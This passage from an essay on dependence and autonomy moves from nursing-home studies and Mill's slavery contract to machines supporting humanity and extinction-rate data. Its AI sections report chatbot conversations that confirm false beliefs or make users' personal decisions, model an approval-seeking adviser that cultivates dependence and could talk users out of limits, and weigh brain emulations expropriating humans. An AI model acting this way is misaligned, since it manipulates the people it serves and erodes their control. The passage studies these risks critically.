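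These observations do not prove that the staff's attention made anyone more dependent, and the residents still did a good deal for themselves without it. *The Process of Successful Ageing* (Baltes and Carstensen, 1996) cites better evidence from research in which residents who had depended on others for self-care became independent again when given prompts, time and rewards. A resident who starts dressing herself once someone gives her the time had not lost the ability.

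But a resident who lets others dress her may have good reason to. Baltes and Carstensen define successful ageing as reaching one's own goals, and one way to do that is to give up some activities in favour of others. If dressing takes a woman forty minutes and most of her strength, she may prefer to leave it to a carer and save her energy for her grandchildren. To the carer, she looks the same as a woman who has learned that needing help brings company. The home could tell them apart by offering both women company whether or not they needed help. The one who wanted company might then begin dressing herself, and the one who was saving her energy would not.

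### Plants, films and visitors

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many nursing-home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. For *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they studied 91 residents of a Connecticut nursing home, excluding anyone who was bedridden or could not communicate. The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose a houseplant to look after and decide which of two evenings to watch a film. When speaking to residents on the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for them. These residents were given a plant that the nurses would water, and the staff told them which evening they would see the film.

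Three weeks later, according to the ratings Langer and Rodin collected, 93% of the fourth-floor residents had improved overall, compared with 21% on the second floor. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 people in the fourth-floor group had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 in the second-floor group (30%). The study became famous for this difference in deaths. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) reports that nearly every introductory psychology course in the country teaches the study, and says that the plants and choices lengthened residents' lives.

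The evidence is weaker than that. If both floors had the same underlying death rate, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in ten. Rodin and Langer published a correction in 1978, after an error in their original calculation had made the difference look far more reliable. The ratings have problems too. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. It also records that Langer and Rodin randomly assigned whole floors rather than individual residents. With one floor in each group, a kinder nurse or a bout of flu on one floor could be mistaken for an effect of responsibility.

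In a related experiment, Richard Schulz assigned residents of a retirement home individually to four groups. Students visited three of the groups for about two months. One group controlled how often the students came and how long they stayed, one only knew in advance when to expect them, and one had visits at random. The fourth group had no visits. Residents who could control or predict the visits did better than the others while the visits lasted. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) checked on everyone 24, 30 and 42 months after the programme ended. The residents who had benefited had declined sharply, while the other two groups had stayed much the same.

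Part of this decline may just have been the loss of a temporary gain, and each group had only about ten people. But residents who had received random visits also lost their visitors and did not decline in the same way, so missing the company is probably not the whole explanation. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the fourth-floor residents in Connecticut had learned to see themselves as capable, whereas their own residents' control depended on a programme and ended with it. On this account, giving dependent people a say in their lives and then withdrawing it is likely to harm them. Both experiments changed how much residents decided, without making them less dependent on nursing or meals.

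### When dependence counts as chosen

These cases suggest four conditions for choosing to depend on others. First, the person needs an acceptable alternative. If a resident can get company only by being helpless, her carers should not be reassured that she chose it. Second, she needs to know what she is giving up, including what the arrangement may do to her, such as weakening her legs if she never stands. Third, she must keep control over later decisions, because agreeing to move into a home does not mean agreeing to a bedtime of half past seven. Fourth, she must be able to reverse her choice.

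A resident can meet the third condition and fail the fourth. Suppose a woman sells her house for £300,000 and moves into a home that costs £50,000 a year more than her pension. She decides everything about her days there. The cheapest flat nearby costs £200,000, so for two years she could still buy it and move out. In the third year she no longer can, although nobody made a decision then and she may not have noticed when it happened.

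| | Acceptable alternative | Knows what she is giving up | Still decides | Can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director with a household staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resident who gets company only when she needs help | No | Perhaps not | Partly | Yes, if staff give her time |
| Osage adult under a guardian | No | Often not | No | Only if officials agree |
| Resident who sold her house | Yes, when she moved | Yes | Yes | Not once the money has gone |

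Residents can meet the four conditions by degrees, and can meet them late, so an ideal of free choice can still apply to life in a care home even if hardly anyone there meets all four. Agich (2003), in *Dependence and Autonomy in Old Age*, argues that liberal accounts of autonomy and individual rights are insufficient for long-term care, and he is surely right that few people choose to need a nursing home. But a man who had no say in moving to one after a stroke may decide a year later that he would rather stay than move in with his sister, and so choose to remain dependent.

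Choosing to depend on someone does not release that person from obligations. A client who hires a nurse freely has as much right to decent care as one who had no alternative. By choosing freely, she mainly loses the complaint that someone else put her in this position.

### Giving up the right to change one's mind

*On Liberty* gives a reason why a competent adult who knowingly agrees to depend on another person for good should still be able to take it back, as the last condition requires. Mill considers a man who sells himself into slavery, and writes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free". Mill thinks we should respect people's choices about their own lives for the sake of their liberty. The man who sells himself gives up every later use of his liberty, so the usual reason for respecting a choice does not support respecting this one.

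People make other choices they cannot undo, such as donating a kidney, having children or spending their savings. These choices rule out some options but leave the rest of a person's life under her own direction. The slave, by contrast, gives someone else authority over choices he cannot yet foresee. The woman who sold her house is in a much better position than the slave because she kept her say over her doctor, her visitors and her vote.

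A court can refuse to enforce a man's contract to serve a master for life without stopping him from serving. It only declines to send the police after him if he leaves, so the refusal is less paternalistic, and less awkward for Mill, than it may look. The refusal does have a drawback, because a man who could bind himself permanently might get a higher price and could need the money for his child's operation. Mill's argument implies that the law should accept that drawback.

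A population could also give up its freedom without a formal agreement. A legal right to take a clinic back from machines is useless once nobody knows how to run one, so people must be able to end their dependence in practice as well as in law. They need not be able to do so immediately, since even a resident who is free to leave her care home may have to give a month's notice.

People who are about to lose the ability to decide anyway are an exception. A woman with early dementia may appoint her daughter as her attorney, and once she loses capacity she can no longer revoke the appointment. This seems reasonable because the disease, not the appointment, takes away her power to decide, and without the appointment a court might choose someone she likes less. Someone in purely relative decline cannot give this reason for an irrevocable handover, because she would keep her power if she didn't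 hand it over.

### Choosing for people not yet born

If people may not sell themselves into slavery, they certainly may not sell their grandchildren, but every generation makes arrangements that its descendants have to live with. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead about nineteen years later, and concluded that constitutions and laws should expire after that period. He did not think a power of repeal was enough, because factions, bribery and unfair representation could prevent a majority from using it. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements, and may fairly owe something for them.

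An agreement to depend on machines could lapse in the same way unless the people then alive renewed it. That would help people who had kept some other way to live. For people with no other source of food or medicine, the expiry date would only bring a threat of disaster every nineteen years, so they would vote to renew the agreement even if they disliked it.

Their contentment, if they were content, would not prove much either. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, discusses two stories about people raised by machines. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), everyone lives alone in a small apartment, where the Machine provides food, medicine and conversation. The society kills infants who promise unusual strength, on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy there, and so makes sure that nobody grows up who would object to it. In Ray Bradbury's "The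 Veldt" (1950), a father takes away the device that paints pictures for his son, so that the boy will learn to paint. The boy, who has never known what he might be missing, says that he wants only to "look and listen and smell".

Any upbringing shapes what people want, however, and nobody thinks that parents wrong their children by raising them with running water. A ban on every decision that later generations cannot undo would be too strict. A more workable rule is that the harder an arrangement will be to undo, the better the reasons for it must be, and the more its makers should do to keep an alternative available. This rule would allow a great deal of dependence on machines, but it would count heavily against a handover that was meant to be permanent.

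### Conversations that people rate highly

Some people already hand over personal decisions to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. They regard a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Deferring to someone does not count by itself, nor does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars. The definition therefore covers something like information and control, but not whether the person can reverse her dependence.

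A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for conversations in which the assistant confirmed a delusion, or in which the user let it judge right and wrong or make personal decisions for them.

| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 |
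| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | about 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but at a hundred million conversations a day the first would come to about 76,000 a day. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and appeared to send the replies word for word. A few regretted it afterwards and said things like "it wasn't me". These users were asking for instructions, unlike the director with the household staff, who gives them.

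Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their values, often with signs of regret. People who haven't yet noticed that they were misled won't complain about it, so their approval is poor evidence that they are in charge.

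The figures are rough. Anthropic employed two of the four researchers, and Claude models did the classifying. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss a woman who regretted a message a week later. People who rate conversations may also not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

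Even so, the ratings raise a problem that Baltes's wards did not have. Staff there rewarded residents for being dependent, whereas a company that trains its assistant on thumbs up may be letting users reward the assistant for making them dependent. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, on 360 prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over. Choosing the answers this model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were, so training of that kind would neither cause the problem nor correct it.

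### Advice that becomes harder to ignore

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that people are free to ignore a chatbot's advice in a single exchange but may not be over a long relationship. His example is someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows every turn and could not find the way alone.

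Let *ε* be the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. Each message can increase her reliance by a fraction *η* of what is left to gain, while a fraction *δ* of her existing reliance fades:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*).

Suppose *η* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.01, and she starts out never following the advice. She then follows it 38% of the time after ten messages and 80% after fifty, and the rate levels off at about 83% without her ever deciding to rely on it that much.

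Oberman asks when an adviser that seeks approval would deliberately encourage dependence. In his numerical example, a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so it immediately lowers approval by 0.1. It also makes the user a little more trusting, which raises approval by 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. These later gains add up to 0.097 in a conversation of fifteen rounds and 0.102 in one of sixteen, so the adviser has reason to manipulate the user only when the conversation lasts at least sixteen rounds, even though its aims are the same in shorter ones.

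This model is mathematical, and nobody has established real values for *η* or *δ*. It also leaves out people who use advice to think of their own plan, as when a driver guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. But it explains why consent at the outset is not enough. A check on the first day measures reliance before the relationship has changed it, much as a form signed on admission to a care home is a poor guide to how a resident will live there two years later.

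Oberman considers two safeguards. The first is a fixed limit on the adviser's influence, which also limits how much control the user can lose from then on. The second is wiping that influence at short intervals, which removes the adviser's reason to cultivate dependence. Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened to the user's life or restores abilities she has lost through disuse. Oberman also stresses that the limit has to come from outside the conversation, because the adviser could talk a user who trusts it out of the limit.

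### Carers who look beyond the present wish

If people approve of what makes them dependent, a good carer apparently has to do more than give them what they ask for. Christian agrees, and says that true care must include empowering people to care for one another and eventually to need no care. It must also consider more than what they want at the moment, because a system that served a compulsive gambler's every wish would only help him gamble.

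The obvious objection is that this lets paternalism back in, since a machine that may override what people want for the sake of what they need is the guardian that earlier arguments were meant to keep out. Christian recognizes this and asks what could justify a refusal. He offers several possible answers, largely through examples about children, but not all of them apply equally well to competent adults.

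A carer might have goals of its own that conflict with the person's. An assistant refuses to help build a bomb for this reason, but the refusal protects other people and so is not paternalism. A carer might instead have an objective idea of what is good for someone. That is enough to justify pulling a child away from an electrical socket, but the threshold view does not let a carer override a competent adult's choices on this basis, and being cleverer gives the carer no better claim to do so. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, even if it means well. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first.

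Christian also suggests that a carer could serve the person's future self, who will be grateful later. But the carer helps to form that future self. A resident whose carers have dressed her for three years may sincerely thank them for it, and so may a user whose assistant has convinced her of something false. Later gratitude is worth more if it comes from someone who has since had accurate information and an alternative, but its worth then comes mostly from those conditions.

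His remaining and most promising suggestion is that when a person's goals conflict, a carer may serve the higher ones. This need not be paternalistic if the person has said which goals are higher, as the chess students could have done by choosing a program that refused to give them answers. But a man who asks his assistant on Sunday not to let him gamble on Friday should be able to cancel the instruction, perhaps after a day's delay, or it would begin to resemble Mill's contract. If the assistant inferred his higher goals itself, he would need to be able to correct it, because a carer who is free to interpret someone's deeper wishes can attribute almost any wish to them.

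A carer can also do much to encourage independence without refusing help. An assistant can decline to flatter, tell someone it doubts a message will sound like her, or ask what she wants to say before drafting it. These responses influence people, but so does every other response, including silence. The staff on Baltes's wards could have stopped teaching dependence without withholding help, by sitting for ten minutes with the woman who was buttoning her own blouse.

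## Retirees and species: support with no expected end

A care home can offer someone a place for life at a fixed price because it can estimate how long its residents will live. In 1965 a French lawyer, André-François Raffray, made a similar bet on one person. He agreed to pay 90-year-old Jeanne Calment 2,500 francs a month until she died, when he would get her flat. She lived to 122. Raffray died first, after paying more than twice what the flat was worth, and his family had to keep paying.

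Machines that promised to support humanity for as long as it existed would have no mortality tables for estimating how long that would be. They could not know how much support they had promised, and people would need the promise to be kept for far longer than anyone's retirement.

### Retirees of a faster world

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson works out what might happen if the first cheap machines with human-level intelligence were brain emulations, or ems. To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. They could then train it for a job and copy it a million times, so people would lose most jobs to ems.

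Hanson expects people to retire quickly but in comfort, living on what they own rather than on a tax they vote for, as Moravec's pensioners do. Humans originally owned everything the em economy grew from, so as a group they could keep a great deal of land, shares and patents. That would not help someone who owned nothing, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he recommends making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance.

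Ems would have to respect this property, and Hanson bases his hope that they would on how workers treat retirees today. Workers do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would endanger the legal, financial and political systems that workers also rely on, and partly because they have social ties to retirees. Ems might hold back for the same reasons if they shared those systems with humans and stayed in touch with them. Hanson admits that the cases differ, because workers expect to retire and ems do not expect to become human. But ems would also retire once they could no longer compete, and would then be vulnerable in similar ways.

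In Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans*, Hanson recounts presenting the idea to about seventy retired people. Many of them still thought that only empathy stopped others from taking their things. He thinks this overlooks the economic reasons for respecting property. Those reasons might outlast empathy if ems became very unlike people. But shared institutions protect a group only while it is hard to make an exception of it. County courts handed the Osage's oil income to guardians without making white Oklahomans' savings any less safe. Ems could likewise pass a law that applied only to human property, leaving their own pensions safe.

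### Caplan's sum

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book critically on Econlib (2016). He agrees that the humans Hanson describes would be very well off, and compares them to shareholders whose employees do the work. But he doubts that this arrangement would last. Ems think much faster than people, so they would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he writes, the chance in one human year would be around 40%.

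Caplan doesn't show the calculation, but about 100 generations would give his figure. The chance that one generation leaves human property alone is 0.995, and the chance that 100 in a row do so is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.61. The chance that at least one of them takes it is therefore

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

If a generation lasts 30 years, 100 generations take 3,000 years, so ems would have to run 3,000 times as fast as people to fit them into one year. Hanson told MIT IDE that ems would typically run 1,000 times as fast. He thinks the whole em era may last only a year or two, so the table gives the risk for both periods.

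| Speed of ems compared with people | Generations in a human year | Chance of expropriation in one year | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 33 | 15% | 28% |
| 3,000 times | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 10,000 times | 333 | 81% | 96% |

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. He had called the retirement "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry, and he could offer few guarantees. In a rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan wrote that his own argument implied humans would probably be wiped out within a year, and asked Hanson whether it was wrong and, if so, why.

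The question is fair, since Hanson had not said what was wrong with the calculation. But Caplan's own figure was below 50%, and it was the chance of losing property rather than of dying, although people who could no longer earn wages might not survive long without it. Caplan also doesn't expect any of this to happen. He thinks employers would copy the most docile workers, and that such ems would pose no serious threat. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure.

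The sum does show that the risk may depend on how fast the supporters live. A widow who relies on her son for twenty years relies on one man, whose character she knows, while people who relied for twenty years on ems running 1,000 times faster would rely on more than 600 generations of them. The last of those generations would be about as far removed from the people they supported as we are from ancestors in the last ice age. Human families support parents and even grandparents, but none has had to decide what it owes a living ancestor that distant. By then the ems' reason to support people would have to be something like law, self-interest or a general concern for people, since it could hardly be gratitude for their upbringing.

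### A small risk over a long time

Slower supporters would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the support has no planned end. If the support has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at some point in *n* years is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 2% over a retirement of 20 years and 63% over 1,000 years. Few retirees would worry about a 2% risk, but accepting the same yearly risk could be reckless for a population that needs support for much longer. To keep the total risk at 2% over 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.002%, a fiftieth of the original.

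This calculation assumes that the risk never changes. If it began at 0.1% and shrank by a hundredth of itself every year, the chance of failure would stay below 10% however long people waited. A slower decline would only delay failure. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the chance of failure would be 7% after 1,000 years and 13% after a million, and would keep rising towards certainty. According to *Decline in extinction rates*, the intensity of extinctions in the fossil record has roughly followed this second pattern, falling in proportion to one divided by time.

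The calculation also assumes that people know the risk. Suppose instead that they think their arrangement is equally likely to be sound, in which case it never fails, or unsound, in which case it has a 0.2% chance of failing each year. The average risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the chance of failure within 1,000 years is 43% instead of 63%. If the arrangement lasts that long, there is an 88% chance that it was sound. Its survival is evidence that people chose well, but does not make it safer, and they will not have that evidence when they choose.

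A loss of support may not be permanent either. The Menominee lost federal protection and later regained it. People who could still run things themselves would have a better chance of recovering from such a loss.

But the risk could also rise. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the human share of income would slowly fall, which is relative decline in wealth. Caplan disagrees because he thinks ems would own nothing. If Hanson is right, ems would gain less and less from robbing people. They could double their wealth while people owned half of everything, but would gain only about 1% once people owned 1%. That might not be worth the disruption, but people would also have less power to cause any. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

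### The theory that species grow old

The support would have an expected end if species grew old, as many palaeontologists once believed they do. *Decadent Dinosaurs* (Fallon, 2023) describes how, from the late nineteenth century, these palaeontologists compared the history of an animal group to an individual's youth, maturity and old age, and called the last stage racial senescence. Alpheus Hyatt thought he saw it in the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of the squid. He believed the shells began uncoiled, became compact in the group's maturity, then grew bizarre ornaments and finally uncoiled again before the group died out. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Way of the Dinosaur*, another palaeontologist, Richard Lull, listed large size, spectacular spines and the loss of teeth among the signs of old age.

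Supporters of the theory started from the comparison and then looked for signs of old age. Hyatt argued from it that giving women rights would hasten human extinction, and others used it to recommend eugenics. After the 1940s the theory gradually disappeared from mainstream palaeontology in the English-speaking world, where explanations based on natural selection and genetics replaced it. People who called a group old had usually been passing judgement on it, which is a reason to be careful about calling humanity old.

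In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen tested whether older groups of organisms were more likely to die out. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the lifespans of 25,000 groups. For each kind of organism, he plotted how many groups had survived to each age, in steps of 10 million years, on a scale where a constant rate of loss gives a straight line. His lines were roughly straight, whereas a similar graph for people bends sharply downwards because few die at 30 and hardly anyone lives past 110. Of 180 families of brachiopods, a kind of shellfish, that lasted at least 10 million years, only four lasted more than 250 million. A loss of about 15% of the remaining families every 10 million years, whatever their age, would produce these figures.

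Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, notes that this pattern is typical of systems with replaceable parts. A town's fire brigade doesn't become frail as its firefighters age, because it recruits new ones. In the same way, a species replaces its old members by reproducing.

Van Valen's explanation is known as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. A species keeps adapting, but its competitors and predators do too. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010) quotes him as writing that a group's effective environment "deteriorates at a stochastic constant rate", meaning randomly but at a steady average pace. This is relative decline, and a species can die out from it, so humanity may not be safe even if it is not ageing.

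Scientists dispute this explanation. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life argues that one species rarely drives another to extinction and that changes in the physical environment matter more. It also points out that extinction rates have varied enormously over time, most obviously during mass extinctions.

Age does sometimes affect the risk of extinction, but not always in the same direction. Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2008), in *The Red Queen Revisited*, found that in most periods older genera (groups of closely related species) of sea creatures were less likely to die out than younger ones. This may be because fragile genera die out early, rather than because genera toughen with age. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, simulated genera whose toughness never changed but which could have good or bad luck in each extinction.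 The fragile ones tended to die first, so the old ones that remained were mostly tough. The simulation matched the real survival rates closely (a correlation of 0.95), and letting genera toughen over time did not noticeably improve the match. An arrangement with machines that had lasted 1,000 years would look safer than a new one for the same reason.

In some crises older groups did worse. According to *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact*, a dinosaur species' age made no difference to its risk of extinction over the Late Cretaceous as a whole, but in the period's last ten million years older species died out faster. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports a similar pattern in insects during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago, and suggests that the old lineages were adapted to the world before the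 crisis. If machines changed the world very quickly, people might be at risk in the same way. They would resemble the emigrant mother, whose abilities suited the country she left, more than a mother with dementia.

Žliobaitė found that the straight line holds for species in the six largest orders of mammals. Humans and their extinct relatives may be an exception, since their older species seem to have been more likely to go extinct. She warns that the data are few and uncertain, and that researchers may have divided the fossils into too many species. Even if the effect is real, it would be a tendency rather than a fixed limit like the one on an individual human life.

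### Humanity as an adolescent

A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, although estimates vary, and *Homo sapiens* is between 200,000 and 300,000 years old. If the risk of extinction doesn't depend on a species' age, humanity can still expect to last another million years, rather than the 700,000 or 800,000 left after subtracting its age. Its risk of extinction over the next thousand years would be about 0.1%. On these figures, natural extinction should hardly affect plans for supporting people.

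In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. If a species' lifespan of a million years corresponds to a human life of 80, humanity, at 200,000 years old, is 16. Ord thinks the comparison fits because humanity, like many 16-year-olds, has become powerful faster than it has become prudent. He puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential) at about 1 in 10,000 a century, but the total risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, mostly from things people do or make. If the total risk stayed at 1 in 6 a century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of getting through the next thousand years. Ord wants to bring the risk down and keep it down, and the earlier sums suggest that both are necessary.

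The figure of 16 depends too much on its assumptions to be worth defending. It rises to 24 if *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years old, and falls to 12 if the species' expected lifespan is also two million years. A species that does not age has no biological stage of life. Still, most of humanity's history may be yet to come, as the comparison suggests.

Comparing humanity to an adolescent also has a disadvantage, because adolescents, unlike elderly parents, usually have guardians. Mill excused despotism over whole peoples because he considered them not yet of age. Machines that agreed with Ord about human imprudence might decide to supervise humanity until it grew up, and might never conclude that it had. A healthy woman of forty who has lost her job to a machine is perhaps a better comparison than either, because she has a long future and needs no guardian.

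### When the parent is not dying

People near the end of life reasonably give up things that would benefit them only later. Suppose a course of physiotherapy causes a woman 10 units of discomfort and then makes her life better by 2 units a year. It is worth having only if she will live for more than five years, so at 95 she may sensibly choose comfort now instead. A population can nearly always expect the benefits to make up for the initial discomfort, because people not yet born will share them. A laboratory may therefore be worth running even if its work takes sixty years to help anyone.

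Settling one's affairs also makes sense only near the end. The expectation of an inheritance gives children a reason to be patient. A son who will inherit his mother's house in ten years has less reason to take it now, but if she were never going to die, he would gain nothing by waiting. In Justice Johnson's account, Georgia similarly lost its reason to wait for Cherokee land when the Cherokee settled down to farm. If humanity means to stay, it may therefore be unwise to call machines its heirs, as Moravec did, and it would be safer if nobody stood to gain from people's disappearance.

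Supporting someone for ever costs much more than supporting them for ten years, but the cost is finite. At a return of 2% a year after inflation, someone who wants to pay a parent £20,000 a year for ten years needs about £180,000 at the start. To pay it for ever, they need £1 million, between five and six times as much, which a rich supporter could set aside at once.

For most families, time is the harder thing to give. A daughter who nurses her mother for ten years may give up a quarter of her working life. A machine that could run as many copies as it needed might give up nothing comparable, so supporting humanity indefinitely could be less of a burden to it than ten years of nursing is to the daughter.

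The promise would still need a limit. If 8 billion people increased by 1% a year, they would number about 168 trillion after a thousand years. Birth rates are now falling in most of the world, so this is only an illustration, but no supporter could sensibly agree to provide for an unlimited number of descendants. Children who support a mother of 85 don't face this difficulty, because she won't have more babies. People who asked for support without an end date would owe their supporters some other limit. They might accept a fixed share of resources and decide among themselves how many people should live on it.

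An open future also requires support that leaves room for change. An old woman's pension can be based on how she lives now, because she probably won't start a business or train as a surgeon. But in two centuries a population will want things that nobody can list today. If machines kept people indefinitely at the standard of living they had when the agreement began, the support would suit their needs at that time but not what they might later become. It would be better to give people some land and capital of their own and the freedom to try things that might fail.

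Finally, the supporters would have to care for people who were not their parents in any sense. Suppose a grown woman's parents have another baby and then become too ill to look after him. Her brother has done nothing for her, so she owes him no gratitude. Most people would still expect her to help if nobody else could, because he needs help and she can give it. They would also expect her to send him to school, because he has his own life to prepare for.
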